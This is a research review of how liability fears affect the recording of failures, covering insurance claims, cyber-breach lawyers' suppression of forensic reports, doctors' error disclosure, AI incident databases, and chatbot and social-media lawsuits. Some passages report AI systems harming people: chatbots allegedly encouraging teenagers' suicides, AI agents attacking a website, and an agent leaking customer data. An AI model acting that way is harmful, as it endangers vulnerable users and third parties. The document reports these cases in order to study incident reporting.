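*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless mileage reached 170.7 million by the end of 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. The later figure is about eight times the distance in the second claims study, but the paper still takes its claims evidence from the two Swiss Re studies. A 2025 analysis by Kusano and colleagues covered 56.7 million miles, but it used crash reports rather than insurance claims.

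Insurers want more than crash reports. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that in July 2026 their trade association NAMIC asked for credible data on how often automated cars cause losses, how severe the losses are, what causes them and what repairs cost. The number of claims also doesn't determine their cost. An underwriter quoted in Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) warns that fewer injuries may not reduce robotaxi liability losses in American courts. Juries may punish a company for a mistake they would forgive in a tired driver, as a Miami jury punished Tesla.

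Some of the missing data may come from Europe. In *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout*, Browning (2026) describes an agreement that covers insurance, claims handling and safety research, starting in Germany. Allianz would handle claims and study safety for the same fleet, though the companies may not have agreed to publish their findings.

### AI exclusions and new AI policies

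Claims involving chatbots, AI agents and other software are harder to find. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that don't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover. An insurer may file a claim under cyber insurance if an agent leaked customer data, or under professional liability if it gave bad financial advice, and in either case might not record that AI was involved.

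Many insurers are now removing AI cover from these policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions. State regulators have approved over 80% of such forms.

The standard clause defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses". A court might decide that a triage rating is a response. The woman's claim would probably still produce a file, because it would fall under the hospital's malpractice policy, while the standard clause applies to general liability policies.

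When an exclusion applies, the insurer has no loss to pay and so no reason to investigate the failure. The business may not report the failure to the insurer, and if it does, the insurer can refuse cover in a short letter. The injured person can still sue, but the evidence then stays with the business and its lawyers, so no insurer can compare the failure with similar ones elsewhere.

Exclusions also affect what businesses tell their insurers. A company whose policy excludes losses caused by AI has a reason to describe a loss as an employee's mistake. The insurer has the opposite incentive, since it can refuse to pay if it proves that AI caused the loss. This might lead to better investigations of the few claims large enough to justify the expense, but only if the company kept logs.

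Some insurers exclude failures of the underlying AI model from coverage. Three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments, so a single defect could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, and these insurers want to avoid paying for all of them. This exclusion could hide especially important failures, because pooled claims are best at revealing defects that appear at many businesses, as they did with the 14 cardiac arrests.

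A few insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. Some add it to an existing policy, often with a low limit, while others sell separate policies for losses from causes such as false outputs, leaked data and copyright infringement. The largest limits are about $50 million. These policies are expensive and often narrow, but insurers will at least be able to identify each claim under them as an AI claim.

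For now, the most ambitious estimate of AI losses in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* uses public incident databases, lawsuits and companies' own disclosures instead of insurance claims. By this estimate, incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80% over the period. The paper warns that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. AI may have become more reliable, but journalists may also have stopped covering routine mistakes.

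### Can insurers collect the missing data?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes the best case that insurance claims can be a source of data on AI failures. An AI developer has detailed logs of its own failures but cannot see its competitors'. Public databases cover many companies but contain little technical detail. An insurer with thousands of customers could have technical detail from many companies, and it can make insurance conditional on good records. The paper proposes that insurers ask for version histories, logs of inputs and outputs, and test results, and require a structured investigation report before settling a major claim. Insurers would then combine the results in a shared database.

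Many of the paper's contributors work for insurers, brokers or a company that underwrites AI risks, so they have a commercial interest in this future. But they explain why insurers might share AI data more readily than cyber data. An AI's error rate doesn't help hackers or expose anyone's personal information. The data also go out of date within months, so an insurer gains little by keeping them private.

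The second point also counts against the proposal, because data that lose their commercial value in months may also lose much of their safety value. The paper concedes that claims can take a year or more to influence underwriting, by which time many of the lessons will be out of date. It calls on insurers to speed this up and to rely on regular testing as well as past losses. An error rate may be useless to a hacker, but it is very useful to a plaintiff who wants to prove that a developer knew about a defect.

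Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat the experience of cyber insurance. They accept that insurers can probably model crashes by self-driving cars, but many other AI failures leave no visible trace. For example, a company hit by malware may never learn that an AI wrote it. They also doubt that insurers will insist on thorough technical assessments, because customers can switch to a competitor that asks fewer questions. In their view, greater liability could lead insurers to help AI companies avoid paying damages without making their products safer. They prefer laws that require companies to report incidents.

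The cyber record makes their prediction more convincing for most AI software. Anaesthetists had a professional society to read the files, a small set of familiar procedures, and injuries that were hard to miss. AI insurers compete with one another, and they cover products that change every few months and whose failures can look like ordinary human error. The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* concludes that governments will probably have to require some disclosure, because voluntary schemes are unlikely to persuade developers to share near misses that could damage their reputations.

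An insurer with many clients has an advantage over the firm that decided against keeping a log, because one client's log can reduce claims from the others. Suppose one insurer covers fifty hospitals that use the same triage tool and asks them all to log the errors that nurses catch. A plaintiff who obtains one hospital's log may win a larger payment from the insurer. But a pattern found in that log could prevent heart attacks at all fifty hospitals, saving the insurer money on each one that would have led to a claim. If fifty competing insurers each covered one hospital and kept their data to themselves, each would bear the full legal risk of its hospital's log and gain only a fiftieth of the benefit.

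## Interviews and surveys of lawyers, clinicians and investigators

Lawyers are one reason cyber insurers' claim files contain so little about victims' safeguards. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed these lawyers and the people who work with them. The interviews are the most detailed evidence that fear of lawsuits keeps people from recording failures. Surveys of doctors and hospital risk managers, who also risk being sued, had more mixed results.

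### How lawyers keep breach findings off paper

The researchers conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022. *Lessons Lost*, a companion paper by Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023), reports interviews with 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people from the insurance industry and five others, including regulators. The main findings about legal practice come from 23 of the lawyers.

A company that discovers a breach usually calls its cyber insurer's hotline, which a law firm often answers. The lawyer then brings in a forensic firm to find out what happened. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged the forensic firm to write a final report, and about half routinely told it not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report less than 5% of the time, because it would have to list "all the screw ups".

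Lawyers also limited what forensic firms wrote in other ways:

- They edited the wording. One lawyer's guideline was "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want a report to say that a particular server was vulnerable.
- They replaced the report with an oral briefing, a few slides or a memo that the lawyer wrote.
- They kept recommendations out. One lawyer worried that a forensic firm would suggest nine improvements, the client would make three, and a later attack would succeed because of one of the other six. The written list would then help a plaintiff show that the client had been careless.
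- They gave outsiders almost nothing in writing. Insurers got phone calls, or slides that they were not allowed to photograph. One of the largest American cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims.

Lawyers were more willing to commission a report if the breached company's security had been good, and least willing if it had been poor or a lawsuit was likely. The existing reports therefore make breached companies look better defended than they were. An AI incident database built from companies' own reports could have the same bias.

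Efforts to secure privilege also slowed some investigations. Some lawyers preferred a forensic firm that had never worked for the victim, because its work would look more like support for legal advice. The new firm had to learn the victim's network during the emergency. Lawyers also limited direct contact between investigators and the victim's staff. One investigator warned that evidence could disappear during the delay.

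Investigators and lawyers disagreed about how much harm this did. Investigators said that new employees had no findings to consult and that IT managers had no report to support a request for a bigger budget. One pointed out that a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block is too long to read out over the phone. Most lawyers thought oral advice was good enough. Both sides have money at stake, since forensic firms often sell the products they recommend and lawyers are hired partly to keep the findings confidential.

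### The Capital One ruling

In 2019 hackers stole the personal data of 100 million Capital One customers. The bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they engaged the forensic firm Mandiant to investigate under Debevoise's direction. Mandiant's report gave a timeline of the attack, explained which defences had failed and recommended fixes.

In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report on the breach to the customers who were suing the bank. Capital One had failed to show that the report would have been different if there had been no prospect of a lawsuit. Mandiant had also been on retainer before the breach. The bank had further weakened its case for keeping the findings private by sharing them with technical staff and managers who could fix the problem.

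One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that clients received written reports about 75% of the time before the ruling and less than 25% of the time after it. Another had received no reports since the ruling, after telling forensic firms not to write any. Investigators also noticed the decline.

The ruling changed the chance that customers' lawyers would get to read a company's report on a breach, but not what the company owed those customers. The lawyers studied here responded much like the firm in the log example, which kept its log when a statute shielded it but not when plaintiffs could obtain it. Privilege matters only because companies can be sued, but here a change in privilege alone seems to have changed what people wrote.

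Hiring an unfamiliar forensic firm, paying it from the legal budget and copying a lawyer into every e-mail are worth the trouble only when it is uncertain whether a court will treat a report as privileged. These precautions would be unnecessary if reports were certain to stay private and useless if plaintiffs were certain to get them. But not writing a report makes sense whenever a plaintiff might obtain it, even if the law is clear.

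Security audits before a breach are a partial test, because the law is fairly clear that they are rarely privileged. Lawyers toned down alarming audits, and one told a team to leave a terrible result in draft. But most interviewees thought companies still commissioned audits. This could be because the law is clearer, or because a company that hasn't been hacked has much less reason to expect a lawsuit.

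The before-and-after comparison has a further weakness, because liability was also rising. *Privilege Under Pressure*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says that data breach lawsuits have increased dramatically since 2020, and suggests that the cause may be a California privacy law that lets plaintiffs claim $100 to $750 per affected person. At those rates, a breach affecting 100,000 Californians could cost a company $10 million to $75 million. Some of the fall in written reports may therefore be a response to more lawsuits, though the lawyers blamed the ruling.

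### Later rulings on breach reports

Courts have since rejected several other attempts to keep breach reports private. The table compares them with Capital One and with an earlier case that the company won.

| Company and year of ruling | How it tried to protect the report | Did the report stay private? | Court's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 2015 | Ran a separate investigation for its lawyers | Yes | Another report served the business |
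| Capital One, 2020 | Had its law firm direct the investigation | No | The bank would have needed a similar report anyway |
| Clark Hill, 2021 | Had its lawyers commission a second report | No | It used that report for business purposes too |
| Rutter's, 2021 | Claimed that it had expected a lawsuit | No | It only suspected a breach when it hired the investigators |
| McMenamins, 2023 | Had outside lawyers hire and direct the investigators | No | The report gave no legal advice and was the only real analysis of the attack |

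Woods and colleagues found Clark Hill, itself a law firm, on five cyber insurers' lists of approved breach lawyers. If such a firm could not protect its own report, its clients have little reason to be confident that they can protect theirs.

In the McMenamins ruling, the court also expected the company to hand over most, if not all, of its e-mails with its lawyers that included the forensic firm. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to assume that privilege will not cover communications with a forensic firm, and to save important updates for phone calls. It adds that many courts have protected forensic reports, so the outcome remains uncertain. In June 2026 guidance reproduced in Mondaq's *Cyber Incident Response*, Greenberg Traurig still suggests hiring investigators through a lawyer to help preserve privilege.

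This advice suggests that clearer law alone would not bring back written reports. If courts consistently refused to protect these reports, companies could stop taking precautions that no longer worked, but they would have even more reason to report by phone instead of in writing.

### Who could still get a report

Some outsiders obtained information despite the lawyers' caution, usually because they could penalise companies that refused. Payment card companies' rules require an approved investigator to examine certain breaches and share the findings with the industry's standards council. A state insurance regulator usually got answers from hacked insurers because it could threaten their licences. One foreign insurer refused to pay a claim until it saw the forensic report, and the client agreed to share it.

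The Federal Trade Commission, which polices companies' data security, had less success. Many lawyers saw little point in cooperating because they thought the agency either was too understaffed to act or would punish a company no matter how much it helped. Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts this, since a company gains nothing by reporting itself if the penalty stays the same.

Most insurers did not insist on seeing reports. They would have to pay part of the damages if a report helped a plaintiff, and they feared losing customers to less demanding competitors.

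### How far to trust the interviews

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common these practices are or what causes them. They found some participants through recommendations from others, and they did not interview companies' in-house lawyers. The 75% figure is one lawyer's estimate from memory.

The central finding is still credible. Lawyers said that they themselves told investigators not to write reports, and they are unlikely to have made this up to impress researchers. Investigators and insurers described the same shortage of reports. The evidence that missing reports lead to worse security is much weaker. Woods and colleagues present the interviewees' views on this only as opinions, because people have an interest in not blaming their own profession.

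The lawyers' fears may also be greater than the risk. Most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, and few of those lawsuits reach discovery. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that law firms specialising in breaches may stress privilege partly to protect their business. If so, what gets recorded depends on who runs the investigation as well as the company's actual liability. A few firms' habits can have a large effect, since four law firms held 38% of the places on the insurers' lists that Woods and colleagues studied.

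### What doctors say and what they do

If the threat of lawsuits keeps doctors from disclosing errors, doctors who face less of that threat should be more open. *US and Canadian physicians' attitudes and experiences regarding disclosing errors to patients* (Gallagher et al., 2006) reports a survey of 2,637 doctors in Canada, Missouri and Washington state. Canadian doctors are generally sued less often than American ones, and the American Medical Association classed both states as "in crisis" over liability (American Medical News, 2006).

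Attitudes in the two countries were similar. Overall, 98% of the doctors thought patients should be told about serious errors, and 58% had told a patient about one. Doctors who expected to be sued were no less supportive of disclosure than the rest. Gallagher concluded that the culture of medicine might matter much more than the malpractice climate.

Canadian doctors were somewhat more supportive than American doctors, with an odds ratio of 1.43 after the researchers accounted for other differences. At that ratio, if half of the American doctors gave the more supportive answer, about 59% of comparable Canadians would. The gap could reflect liability or any other difference between the two countries' medical systems.

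In a companion paper, *Choosing your words carefully* (2006), the same doctors read a description of a serious error and chose what they would say to the patient. Only 42% chose words that explicitly admitted an error, while 56% would mention the harm but not the error. 19% would volunteer nothing about the cause. Canadian doctors would again disclose more.

Nearly all of these doctors supported disclosure in principle, but fewer than half said they would use the word "error" or an equivalent in a specific case. A survey that asked only about principles would have made doctors look far more open than they are. Even the lower figure is based on what doctors expected to say, and they might say something different in a real conversation.

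The doctors were also more likely to admit an error that the patient would probably notice. Of those given an obvious error, 51% explicitly mentioned it, compared with 32% of those given a less obvious one. A doctor could just as easily leave out an AI rating that the patient never saw.

The evidence suggests that liability has less effect on whether doctors file incident reports than on whether they tell patients about errors. *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (Joanna Schwartz, 2013) reviews comparisons of what doctors actually did. Doctors in specialties with few lawsuits did not report more errors than those in specialties with many. Doctors in New Zealand, where patients can rarely sue over treatment injuries, underreported almost as much as American doctors. A 2003 survey of the 50 American states found about the same underreporting whether or not the reporting system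 was confidential.

These comparisons support Hyman and Silver's view that liability is not the main cause of silence. They are better evidence than opinion surveys because they concern what people do, but they are still rough, because a doctor who doesn't know or believe that reports are confidential won't be reassured by the rule.

Surveys that ask staff why they don't report errors are harder to interpret. In *Medical errors*, a study of a hospital in Kuwait, 54.7% of participants said they did not report errors. They blamed the organisation's culture (56.5%), lack of knowledge (47.6%) and complicated forms (38.1%). *Medical errors* also lists fear of legal action among other reasons, but gives no percentages for these, so we can't tell how it ranks. Respondents might also have counted fear of a lawsuit as a problem with the culture.

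The setting affects the answers too. At the workshops described in *Disclosure following a medical error*, hospital administrators agreed with transparency but also spoke of the need to "deny and defend" to protect the institution. Participants spoke in front of colleagues and supervisors, so they may have withheld other views.

### Hospital risk managers

Risk managers handle a hospital's legal claims, so they should know better than most staff whether lawyers discourage openness. Schwartz interviewed 35 people, mostly in risk management and patient safety, and received 413 replies to a survey of a national association's members. Her interviewees said hospitals used to be secretive about errors but had become more open with patients and staff.

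They said the change happened because laws required hospitals to disclose some errors, hospitals found that disclosure and apology reduced their legal costs, and risk managers had become more interested in safety. They also said staff could discuss errors more freely inside the hospital because the law kept many of those discussions out of court.

This last reason complicates Schwartz's conclusion that lawsuits do little to prevent openness. Hospitals may talk openly about errors partly because legal protection already limits the risk. According to the Jotwell review of her study, some risk managers were reluctant to discuss cases in litigation, and gaps in the legal protection for internal reviews had shaped some hospitals' safety work. Breach investigators have no comparable protection, which may be one reason their lawyers are so much more cautious.

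Hospitals also learned from being sued. More than 85% of survey respondents said they often or sometimes used legal complaints and notices of claims to learn about safety, and over 80% found trends in claims useful. Lawsuits revealed problems that the hospital's own reporting system had missed, and sworn testimony added details about known events. Still, respondents found ordinary incident reports more useful than any information from lawsuits.

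An organisation has to make an effort to learn from lawsuits. Schwartz's earlier research found that only a small fraction of police departments used information from them to improve their performance. A developer could likewise settle a claim over its triage tool without telling its engineers what the plaintiff had found.

The survey's response rate was only about 8%, although some of the association's members were ineligible because they did not work in hospitals. Schwartz notes that people who thought lawsuits harmed safety may have been less likely to reply. Risk managers also have a reason to say their work improves safety, and they may not know what nurses leave out of reports. Her study is good evidence that many hospitals learn from lawsuits, but weaker evidence that staff no longer fear being sued.

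### What AI practitioners add

Research on AI practitioners has added little so far. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) used interviews and a survey to find which failures worry developers who build on other companies' models, and compared them with 874 cases from the AI Incident Database. The comparison could help identify failures that the database misses, but the study did not test whether developers put less in writing when they fear a lawsuit.

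Two other papers name liability as an obstacle without measuring its effect. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) warns that unresolved legal questions, including those about liability, may discourage full reporting. It also notes that many developers delete data quickly or never keep it, which would hamper an investigation even if nobody feared a lawsuit. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) lists uncertainty about liability as one obstacle, along with privacy and antitrust law, worries about reputation and a lack of training.

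The cyber interviews are therefore the closest evidence for AI failures, especially when an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, because the victim would probably call the same insurers, lawyers and forensic firms. For a faulty triage rating, the hospital evidence may be a better guide, although the developer would not necessarily have the same legal protections as the hospital.

A study of AI incidents could avoid some of these weaknesses by asking about specific events instead of general fears. Researchers could ask a developer's engineers whether anyone wrote a report on each of its last ten serious failures, who made that decision, and whether that person already knew the cause. They could then check the answers against the documents. If lawyers stopped reports mainly when the developer appeared to be at fault, that would be much stronger evidence than engineers saying in a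 survey that they worried about being sued.

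## What AI incident databases contain and what lawsuits add

Nobody seems to have checked AI developers' internal files in this way yet. Most research on AI failures relies on public incident databases, whose entries come largely from the news. Two of the largest databases are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies.

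### How the databases choose their entries

A nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database. In mid-November 2026, the newest entry on the database's home page was incident 1828. That number only roughly indicates the database's size, because editors can retire duplicates.

Each entry in the AI Incident Database covers one event, and editors attach every source about that event to it. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or a near miss, and adequate evidence. Editors must also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

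A near miss counts only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. If a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, the event qualifies, but if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, it usually doesn't. A nurse overruling an AI's bad triage rating is harder to classify, because the guide's definition of an AI system can include its human operators, so an editor might treat her check as a built-in safeguard. In practice, editors would rarely have to decide, because no public source would mention the event.

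The guide also normally excludes errors that occur only in testing and security weaknesses that nobody has exploited. Much of what a developer knows about its own failures would therefore not qualify as an incident, even if the developer reported it.

The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of editors. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process:

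1. A news service groups articles about the same event and passes on those that mention AI, about 1,000 events a day.
2. Language models sort the events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news.
3. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from the top three articles.
4. The software looks for similar events already in the monitor and merges those that match.

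In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards. Many were not failures of any AI system. One entry covered a speech by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service about the dangers of AI. Two others covered the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, which investors had sold because they feared AI would break its encryption.

The databases also treat lawsuits differently. If a family sues a year after an accident, editors at the AI Incident Database add the lawsuit to the existing entry. The OECD's software stops adding articles to an incident after four days, and the OECD warns that the software is likely to count later coverage as a separate event. The lawsuit could therefore appear there as an extra incident.

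### Who supplies the information

Neither database seems to have a published breakdown of its sources by type, but their rules and outside studies give a rough picture.

| Source | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Press | Main source | Only source |
| Courts | Accepts filings and rulings; share unknown | Plans to add rulings |
| Companies | Accepts disclosures, but official responses are rare | Only what the press reports |
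| Users and the public | Anyone can submit, usually a published source | Plans to accept submissions |

The AI Incident Database also takes new entries from sources outside the press. Of the five latest reports on its home page in mid-November, only one came from a news agency. The others were a Japanese city's notice about a bus crash, a medical school's letter to patients about misused data, a Slovenian medical association's warning about a deepfake, and a research group's account of AI agents that had attacked its website. The city and the medical school were reporting on their own projects. Five reports are too few to estimate what share comes from each kind of source, but they show that some deployers publish their own failures.

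Few companies explain their AI failures to the database. For *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents in the database and the 4,743 reports attached to them. Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged official responses from developers and deployers, hoping to learn what went wrong. Only five of the 163 tagged reports were statements that the responsible organisation had volunteered. Most of the others recorded reactions from victims and politicians, or comments that journalists had obtained. Even the five volunteered statements revealed almost nothing about what the organisation had learned.

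Companies that answered journalists often blamed someone else. When a sepsis algorithm made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer replied that hospitals could tailor it to their own practice. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running AI-written articles under invented names, said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. Such answers might help in court, but a company worried only about its reputation would probably give them too.

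It is hard to tell whether developers or deployers respond more often, because only 48 incidents had any tagged response and most of those responses came from outsiders. When one company had both built and deployed the system, about 4% of incidents had a tagged response, compared with about 6% of the rest. If that difference is real, it may be because a company with nobody else to blame has more reason to keep quiet.

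American securities law requires listed companies to publish filings for investors and makes them liable if they mislead investors about important risks. *Whose Risks Count?* matched 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved. Companies had already warned investors about the relevant kind of risk in 58% of incidents where they had supplied the AI, 38% where they had both supplied and deployed it, and 24% where they had only deployed it. Five companies account for about three-quarters of the incidents, so these differences may reflect a few firms' habits.

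The kind of harm made a bigger difference. Companies disclosed the relevant risk, before or after the event, for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. *Whose Risks Count?* suggests this is because no particular person or group can make a company pay for harm to society. Fraud fits the same explanation, since companies never disclosed the risk in 42% of fraud incidents and the law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post. However, the study did not measure what any incident cost a company, so it cannot confirm the explanation.

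Even where liability seems to lead to disclosure, companies mostly give general warnings, such as "AI may produce inaccurate output." An engineer at another firm would learn very little from them. In their filings, companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

The databases contain even less from injured people themselves. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children from three databases and found no child's own account in any of them. Each incident had reached the databases through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. Sudden events that lead to legal action were more likely to appear than slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot.

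### A test against mandatory reports

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

The two monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together and 0 that they had no linear relationship. The database had no incidents in 54% of months and never more than four in a month, while the state received between 1 and 22 collision reports every month. Allowing for slow press coverage hardly improved the correlation.

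Part of the mismatch probably arises because the database count seems to include Tesla crashes in which a human was supervising, and a few incidents outside California. Still, if counts from the database are this poor a guide to crashes on public roads, they are unlikely to be a better guide to failures inside hospitals or banks.

The state's mileage records also show why incident counts alone mislead. From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while self-driving cars drove many more miles. Incidents per mile therefore appeared to fall, but the decline was not statistically significant.

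### Why companies do not contribute

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, expected companies to become major contributors. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that this has not happened after eight years, and he blames liability. Incident records document harm, which a plaintiff needs to prove. In discovery, a company may have to hand over a frank account of what went wrong, so the companies that best understand AI failures are the most reluctant to record them.

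McGregor says that many companies instead collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws. These records help engineers without describing anything as harm. But the different name gives companies little protection in discovery, and its main effect may be to make the records harder for outside researchers to compare.

McGregor has discussed incident reporting with companies and governments for years, so he is well placed to hear their reasons. But he names no company that refused to contribute and cites no internal policy. The timing is also a problem for his explanation. He points to recent lawsuits as evidence of growing liability, yet companies were already not contributing when courts rarely treated software as a product. Older fears of negligence claims could explain some of that, but so could several other things:

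- **No duty to report.** Makers of cars and medical devices are sued often and still file thousands of reports, because the law requires them to.
- **Reputation.** An entry permanently links a named company to a harm, and competitors and journalists can search for it.
- **Trade secrets.** A useful report might reveal how a model works, what data it uses or which customers have it.
- **Cost and confusion.** Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and used different definitions, and only three let people report anonymously. Many researchers who find flaws did not know that some of the channels existed.

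The lack of a duty to report is probably the most important of these. A company that volunteers a report gains little and takes on some risk, even if a lawsuit is unlikely. Liability may well be one reason companies don't contribute, but removing it probably wouldn't be enough to make them start. Hospitals' device reports are shielded from lawsuits, and hospitals still file few of them.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

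Chatbots usually save conversations in the user's account, so a family can often read the most important evidence before it sues. The Benavides plaintiffs, by contrast, needed a hacker to recover Tesla's data. A family suing over a chatbot still needs discovery to learn what the company's tests showed and how many other users had similar conversations.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to chatbots playing invented characters, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February. Her complaint made parts of his conversations with the chatbot public and alleged that the company had knowingly offered children a dangerous product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. No court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death.

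In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families without disclosing the terms. A trial might have shown what Character.AI knew about similar conversations. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI went bankrupt that October after struggling with revenue as well as lawsuits. Bankruptcy normally pauses American lawsuits against a company, and it may also leave the company's old records with a buyer with no interest in studying them.

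In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI's own system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content without anyone intervening. OpenAI denied causing his death and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It gave the court the full conversations under seal, so the public can't check what either side left out.

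On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Two months later it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. The estimate is a rate among weekly users, which no incident database can provide, although ChatGPT did not necessarily fail in these conversations. The lawsuit and its publicity may have prompted OpenAI to publish the estimate, but so may concern for users or pressure from regulators.

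Later lawsuits and police investigations have produced more database entries. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, 11 of which concerned chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar risks (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). At least eight of the 11 named ChatGPT or one of its models, which may only reflect ChatGPT's popularity and the attention it gets from lawyers and reporters. Most of these entries describe allegations, such as one in which ChatGPT "was alleged to have aided" the planning of a mass shooting at a Florida university.

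### The social media verdict and Meta's lawyers

In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. TikTok and Snap, also defendants, had settled before the trial on undisclosed terms. McGregor counts about 2,000 other lawsuits awaiting the outcome. The platforms use AI to choose what users see, but the claims also covered features such as endless scrolling, so the case was only partly about AI. The verdict concerned one plaintiff and does not establish how often the platforms harm teenagers.

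Related lawsuits revealed internal research. In a federal case, plaintiffs described a 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. The plaintiffs allege that Meta hid evidence of harm, while Meta says the study's method was flawed. The plaintiffs' brief became public in November 2025, but many of the documents it quoted were still sealed, so readers could not easily judge who was right.

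Further settlements have made such documents less likely to come out at trial. YouTube settled with a minor who was due to be a plaintiff in the second California trial (Jones, 2026, *Google’s YouTube settles case over social media harm to children*). The settlement was confidential and came a month before the trial (Patton, 2026, *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*). In August, Meta settled with dozens of states, which ABC News describes as the end of one of the company's biggest legal fights (*A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*, 2026). Meta still faces other cases.

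A separate dispute concerns whether Meta's lawyers discouraged its researchers from recording harm to teenagers. The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 and asked for messages that Meta considered privileged. In October 2025 a judge ordered Meta to hand some of them over. She found evidence that lawyers had advised researchers to remove or block parts of their findings to limit the company's liability. Privilege does not cover legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud, and she ruled that this exception applied. Meta replied that these were ordinary legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any research.

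The judge ruled only on whether the District could have the messages, not on whether Meta had broken the law or its platforms had harmed anyone.

Current and former Meta employees made similar allegations to Congress in September 2025, saying that lawyers had screened, and sometimes blocked, research on children's safety in virtual reality. According to documents they provided, lawyers suggested that researchers do sensitive work under privilege or avoid words such as "illegal". Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in virtual reality since 2022.

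These allegations closely resemble what breach lawyers told interviewers and what GM taught engineers in its training material. If accurate, they are the best evidence so far that fear of liability affects records at a large AI company. But the employees said the screening began after a former colleague leaked internal research in 2021, embarrassing Meta worldwide. Fear of another leak could have led to much of the same advice even if nobody could sue.

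### A hypothetical comparison of two products

Suppose two AI products each fail 100 times a year. One company operates its product itself, can see most failures and logs 80. The other sells its product to users who are liable for any harm, and only 20 failures are logged. Then a widely reported lawsuit leads users of the second product to come forward.

| | Actual failures | Logged before the lawsuit | Logged after the lawsuit |
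|---|---|---|---|
| Company-operated product | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Product whose users are liable | 100 | 20 | 60 |

Before the lawsuit, the company-operated product looks four times worse than the other product. Afterwards, the other product appears to have become three times as dangerous in a year, although neither has changed. The lawsuit has prompted more reports, an effect called stimulated reporting that lawsuits also cause for drugs and medical devices.

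The bias can also hide a real improvement. If the second company responds to the lawsuit by halving its failures to 50, and users report 60% of them, the log will contain 30 reports. That is more than the original 20, so an analyst might conclude that the lawsuit made the product less safe.

The numbers are based on the assumption that companies log more when they operate the product themselves. This isn't always true, as Tesla's extensive crash data show, but the calculation works the same way whichever product has the better log.

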